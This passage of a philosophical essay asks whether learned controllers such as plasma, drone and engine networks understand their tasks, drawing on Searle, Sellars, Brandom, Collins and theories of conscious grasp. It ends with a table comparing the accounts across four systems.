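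*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* treats success in controlling something as evidence of understanding but not as the ultimate criterion, because people can also understand things they can't influence, such as past events. Good control doesn't guarantee understanding either, since a lookup table can control something well without understanding it.

One way to end the dispute is to distinguish kinds of understanding. Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, lists pragmatic understanding, roughly the ability to do something, alongside explanatory understanding. The plasma controllers clearly have the pragmatic kind. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, takes a position in between. On this view, understanding why something happens requires having a representation of a successful explanation and being able to use it to form rational intentions in a wide range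 of conditions. This requirement doesn't mention speech, so a controller that can't speak could qualify. But it would have to contain an explanation, and so far researchers have found only forecasts and plans in such networks.

### Searle's room and the robot

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He identifies the characters by their shapes and uses the rulebook to work out which characters to send back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Since a computer running a program does only what the man does, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

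Some critics replied that the room was too isolated. They argued that if the program ran in a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would get their meaning from the things the robot saw and handled. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, set out Searle's answer and agree with it. Searle answered that the critics had conceded that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. He also argued that the camera and limbs would not help, because the camera only gives the man more symbols, and he doesn't know that some of the symbols he sends back drive motors.

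Learned controllers have had sensors and actuators from the start. To apply Searle's answer to the racing drone, replace its processor with a man who receives 24 numbers, does the arithmetic and sends out four. He would have no idea that he was flying anything. (At ten seconds per multiplication he would also need more than a day for each command, so he would have to be superhumanly fast.)

Part of Searle's answer has little force here. Someone who thinks the drone knows how to fly can accept that the knowledge isn't only a matter of symbols, since a file of weights can't fly. The man's ignorance is also weaker evidence than in the Chinese case. We conclude that he understands nothing because he couldn't say what the numbers are about, but the sugar-factory players couldn't say much about their skill either. Searle could fairly reply that the players at least knew they were running a factory.

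Other critics of Searle said that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer works less well for a controller. The man could memorise all the weights, but the sensors, motors and air would still be outside his head, and the skill depends on the loop that runs through them.

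That doesn't show that anything in the loop has a meaning. The best candidate is a quantity such as *z*, the engine controller's record of the load. Unlike the Chinese characters for "hamburger", which stay the same when hamburgers change, *z* changes with the load. That isn't enough for meaning, because a tree's rings match its age and mean nothing to the tree. The controller also sets its push according to *z*, which brings *z* closer to having a meaning. Even so, nothing determines whether *z* means "the load is 3" or "push with a force of 3", because the controller uses *z* for nothing else.

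Bishop and Nasuto also endorse a 2026 argument by Alexander Lerchner. In a robot, sensors turn physical forces into voltages, and a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltages into numbers. The program works only on the numbers, and actuators turn its results back into forces. Lerchner concludes that the program is as cut off from the world as Searle's man, and that running it can't produce conscious experience.

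This describes the tokamak networks well, but it doesn't fit Watt's governor, which turns nothing into numbers, or Thompson's circuit, which relied on the physical quirks of its chip. Both devices are in direct physical contact with what they respond to, yet few people would say they understand more than a digital network does, so such contact can't be all that the digital networks lack.

Bishop and Nasuto suggest that understanding also depends on metabolism and self-organisation, which they think give an organism's states a significance of their own. An animal that controls its temperature badly may die, whereas a tokamak controller that loses the plasma has failed only by the physicists' standards. Trial and error does give a controller a score, but people define the score, and it no longer affects the racing network once training ends. This difference between controllers and animals is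 real, but it seems to bear more on whether anything matters to the controller than on how much information about the plasma its internal states give it.

### The space of reasons

In 1956 the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that responding reliably to something, as a thermometer responds to temperature, is not yet knowledge. In his view, to say that someone knows something is to place them in a "space of reasons", where people justify what they say. Robert Brandom later developed the point with the example of a parrot trained to squawk "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot makes the same noise at the same times as a person would, but only the person knows that something red is coloured and not green, and what would count for or against calling it red.

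Sellars told a story about John, who works in a tie shop with new electric lights. John says a tie is green, but a friend takes it outside, where they see that it is blue. John learns that he can't trust his colour reports under those lights, and starts to say the tie only looks green. Sellars thought that to know something's colour, a person must also know when such reports are reliable.

The engine controller can't learn John's lesson, because nothing in it can detect a faulty speed sensor. If engineers fitted three sensors and had the controller ignore any reading that disagreed with the other two, it would respond to one good reason for doubt. Brandom would probably see the modified controller as a more reliable parrot, because it still couldn't use the disagreement for anything else, such as doubting yesterday's readings.

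The usual objection is that this demand excludes too much. A one-year-old who pulls a blanket to reach the toy on top of it can't justify doing so, and neither can a dog that runs to the door when its owner picks up the lead. Brandom accepts that his theory excludes them. He distinguishes sentience, the kind of awareness that people share with many animals, from sapience, which requires a grasp of reasons, and his theory covers only sapience, which is close to explicit understanding. If the theory showed that controllers understand nothing, it would also show that the child understands nothing, but the child plainly understands something about blankets.

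Some learned controllers also have a little of the structure Brandom requires. In the Sokoban network, one step of a path leads to the next and rules out rival paths, rather as "red" implies "coloured" and excludes "green". But for Brandom, making a claim also means taking responsibility for it, and other speakers can challenge the claim and ask for support. Researchers can edit the Sokoban network's activity, but nobody can ask it to justify a path.

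### Skill that belongs to a community

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks some knowledge belongs to groups, not individuals. In 1974 he published a study of British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and these people often didn't know which details mattered.

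Learned policies spread differently, since anyone can copy the racing network's weights to another drone without knowing what the weights do. The copy will fly, but the people who receive it won't have learned anything.

Collins later distinguished three sorts of tacit knowledge, which Chuma and colleagues call relational, somatic and collective. Relational knowledge is unstated only because of circumstances, for example because nobody has surveyed it all or someone keeps it secret. Somatic knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body. A cyclist needs collective knowledge to ride safely in traffic, because who gives way depends on local customs, which differ between cities and change over time. Collins saw no obstacle in principle to a machine that balances, but he thought riding in traffic required taking part in a society.

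This demand is irrelevant to most of the controllers described so far. A controller can hold a plasma in place, for example, without belonging to a community. Physicists supply the community's knowledge earlier, when they decide which shapes are worth producing and how much error matters, and build those decisions into the reward. A controller that had to revise its own goals as physicists' interests changed would need much more of that knowledge.

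Mathematics has a recent example of knowledge without a community around it. In July 2026 someone announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with an AI model called Fable. According to Chuma and colleagues, a short calculation is enough to check the counterexample, but the mathematician Terence Tao still had to work through it to make sense of it. Tao has also observed that people who obtain results this way often can't answer questions or give talks about them, so fewer seminars and collaborations follow. Chuma and colleagues call such results rootless. A plasma controller that works for reasons nobody knows is similar, except that physicists have no short calculation to check it with.

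### Conscious understanding

Some philosophers think that understanding is partly a matter of conscious experience. In 1994 Galen Strawson compared two men listening to the same news in French, one of whom spoke only French and the other only English. Both heard the same sounds, but Strawson argued that their experiences differed because only one understood. In 2017 David Bourget argued that fully grasping a proposition is itself a kind of conscious experience. Someone born without colour vision can believe that ripe tomatoes are red and draw many correct conclusions from it, but on Bourget's view they don't fully grasp what they believe.

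If this is right and the racing network has no experiences, then it grasps nothing about flying, no matter how many races it wins. Its performance can't show whether it has experiences. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point with an imaginary zombie, a creature physically identical to a person but without experience, which would fly a drone just as well as the person. The host of Brain Inspired suggested to de Regt that a zombie could understand things on de Regt's account.

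People can steer around things they don't consciously see. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man whose strokes had destroyed the main visual area on both sides of his brain. He was blind by every standard test, but he walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any, and he wasn't aware of having avoided anything.

People can also feel that they understand something better than they do. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Barman and colleagues cite this work to support their view that mental states are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

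Bourget could reply that grasping something consciously is different from feeling confident that one has grasped it, and that the blind man didn't understand the corridor he walked through. Both replies are reasonable. But a demand for consciousness gives engineers nothing they could test by running the controller. They would need to know which physical processes produce experience, and researchers disagree about that even for animals. (Searle and Bishop and Nasuto all allow that an artificial system might be conscious if it had the right physical organisation.)

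### Adding a language model

Engineers could try to supply the missing explanations by connecting a controller to a language model. The combined system could answer questions about the engine, explain why the steam valve had opened and draw conclusions from its own statements. It would appear to meet the demands of both Hills and Brandom. How far it actually met them would depend on how the controller and the language model were connected.

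In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. They showed a chicken's claw to the half that controlled speech and a snowy scene to the other half. The hand controlled by the other half then pointed to a picture of a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him why, he said at once that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. His explanation was fluent and sensible but had nothing to do with the real cause. Bainbridge worried that process operators' reports could be wrong in the same way.

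A simple way to test whether the language model reads the engine controller's *z* is to change *z* so that it records a heavier load than the real one. If the model reads *z*, its answer should be that the controller is pushing harder because of a heavy load. That answer would be wrong about the load but right about why the controller is pushing harder. If the model instead composes its answer from general knowledge of engines, it will give another plausible explanation.

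Reasons should also affect what the controller does. Suppose an operator tells the system that the speed sensor is broken and reads low. If the language model's reply agrees and clearly explains the danger, but the controller keeps opening the valve, the system is only describing a skill. If the controller stops relying on the sensor, the system as a whole has done what John did in the tie shop.

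A plasma controller with hundreds of thousands of weights is harder to explain. The language model could give a good textbook account of why tall plasmas are unstable, and might well understand plasmas in de Regt's sense. But to explain why the network chose particular voltages, it would have to find the states inside the network that produced them, and those states may not correspond to anything in the textbooks. Fluency would not help it find them, and researchers who study the inside of a network face the same problem.

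Collins's own career suggests that describing a skill from outside can take a lot of understanding. He spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves and learned to discuss their work without doing it, an ability he called interactional expertise. In 2006 he and a physicist answered the same seven questions, and nine specialists compared the answers. Seven couldn't tell who was the physicist, and two chose Collins. Chuma and colleagues are harsher about language models, comparing them to the sophists of ancient Greece, skilled at producing conviction without knowledge. Collins's success doesn't refute this, because he had learned from physicists who could correct him. A language model that passed the tests with *z* and the broken sensor would get some correction of that kind from the engine.

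### The accounts applied to four systems

In the table, the plasma controller is Degrave and colleagues' network for controlling 19 coils, and the chess network is like AlphaZero's but runs without search. The general agent meets the conditions of Richens and colleagues' theorem and has no language. The philosophers themselves gave few of the verdicts; most follow from applying their accounts, and some are debatable. Several of the accounts concern knowledge or belief rather than understanding.

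| Account and main requirement | Thermostat | Plasma controller | Chess network | General agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldman: beliefs from a reliable process | Only if a switch position is a belief | Only if it has beliefs | Perhaps, in ordinary games | Perhaps |
| Ryle: readiness to correct lapses and improve | No | Corrects the plasma but no longer learns | No longer learns | Only if it keeps learning |
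| Stanley and Williamson: knowing a fact about how to act | Very doubtful | Doubtful | Possible | Possible |
| Davies: one cause behind a family of responses | Yes, for one rule | Unknown | Some evidence | Unknown |
| Freeborn: an internal model that yields predictions | Barely, if at all | Unknown | Yes, probably in fragments | Encodes a model, but may not use it |
| Dennett: beliefs and goals that help predict it | Hardly | To some extent | Yes | Yes |
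| Hills: following, giving and extending explanations | No | No | No | Some inferences, no explanations |
| De Regt: explanation from an intelligible theory | No | No | No theory found | Not shown |
| Searle: more than running a program | No | No | No | Not from its program alone |
| Sellars and Brandom: giving and asking for reasons | No | No | No | No, without language |
| Collins: taking part in a community | Not needed for its task | Not needed for its task | Not needed for its task | Needed for goals that depend on customs |
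| Strawson and Bourget: conscious grasp | Very unlikely | No evidence | No evidence | Performance can't settle it |
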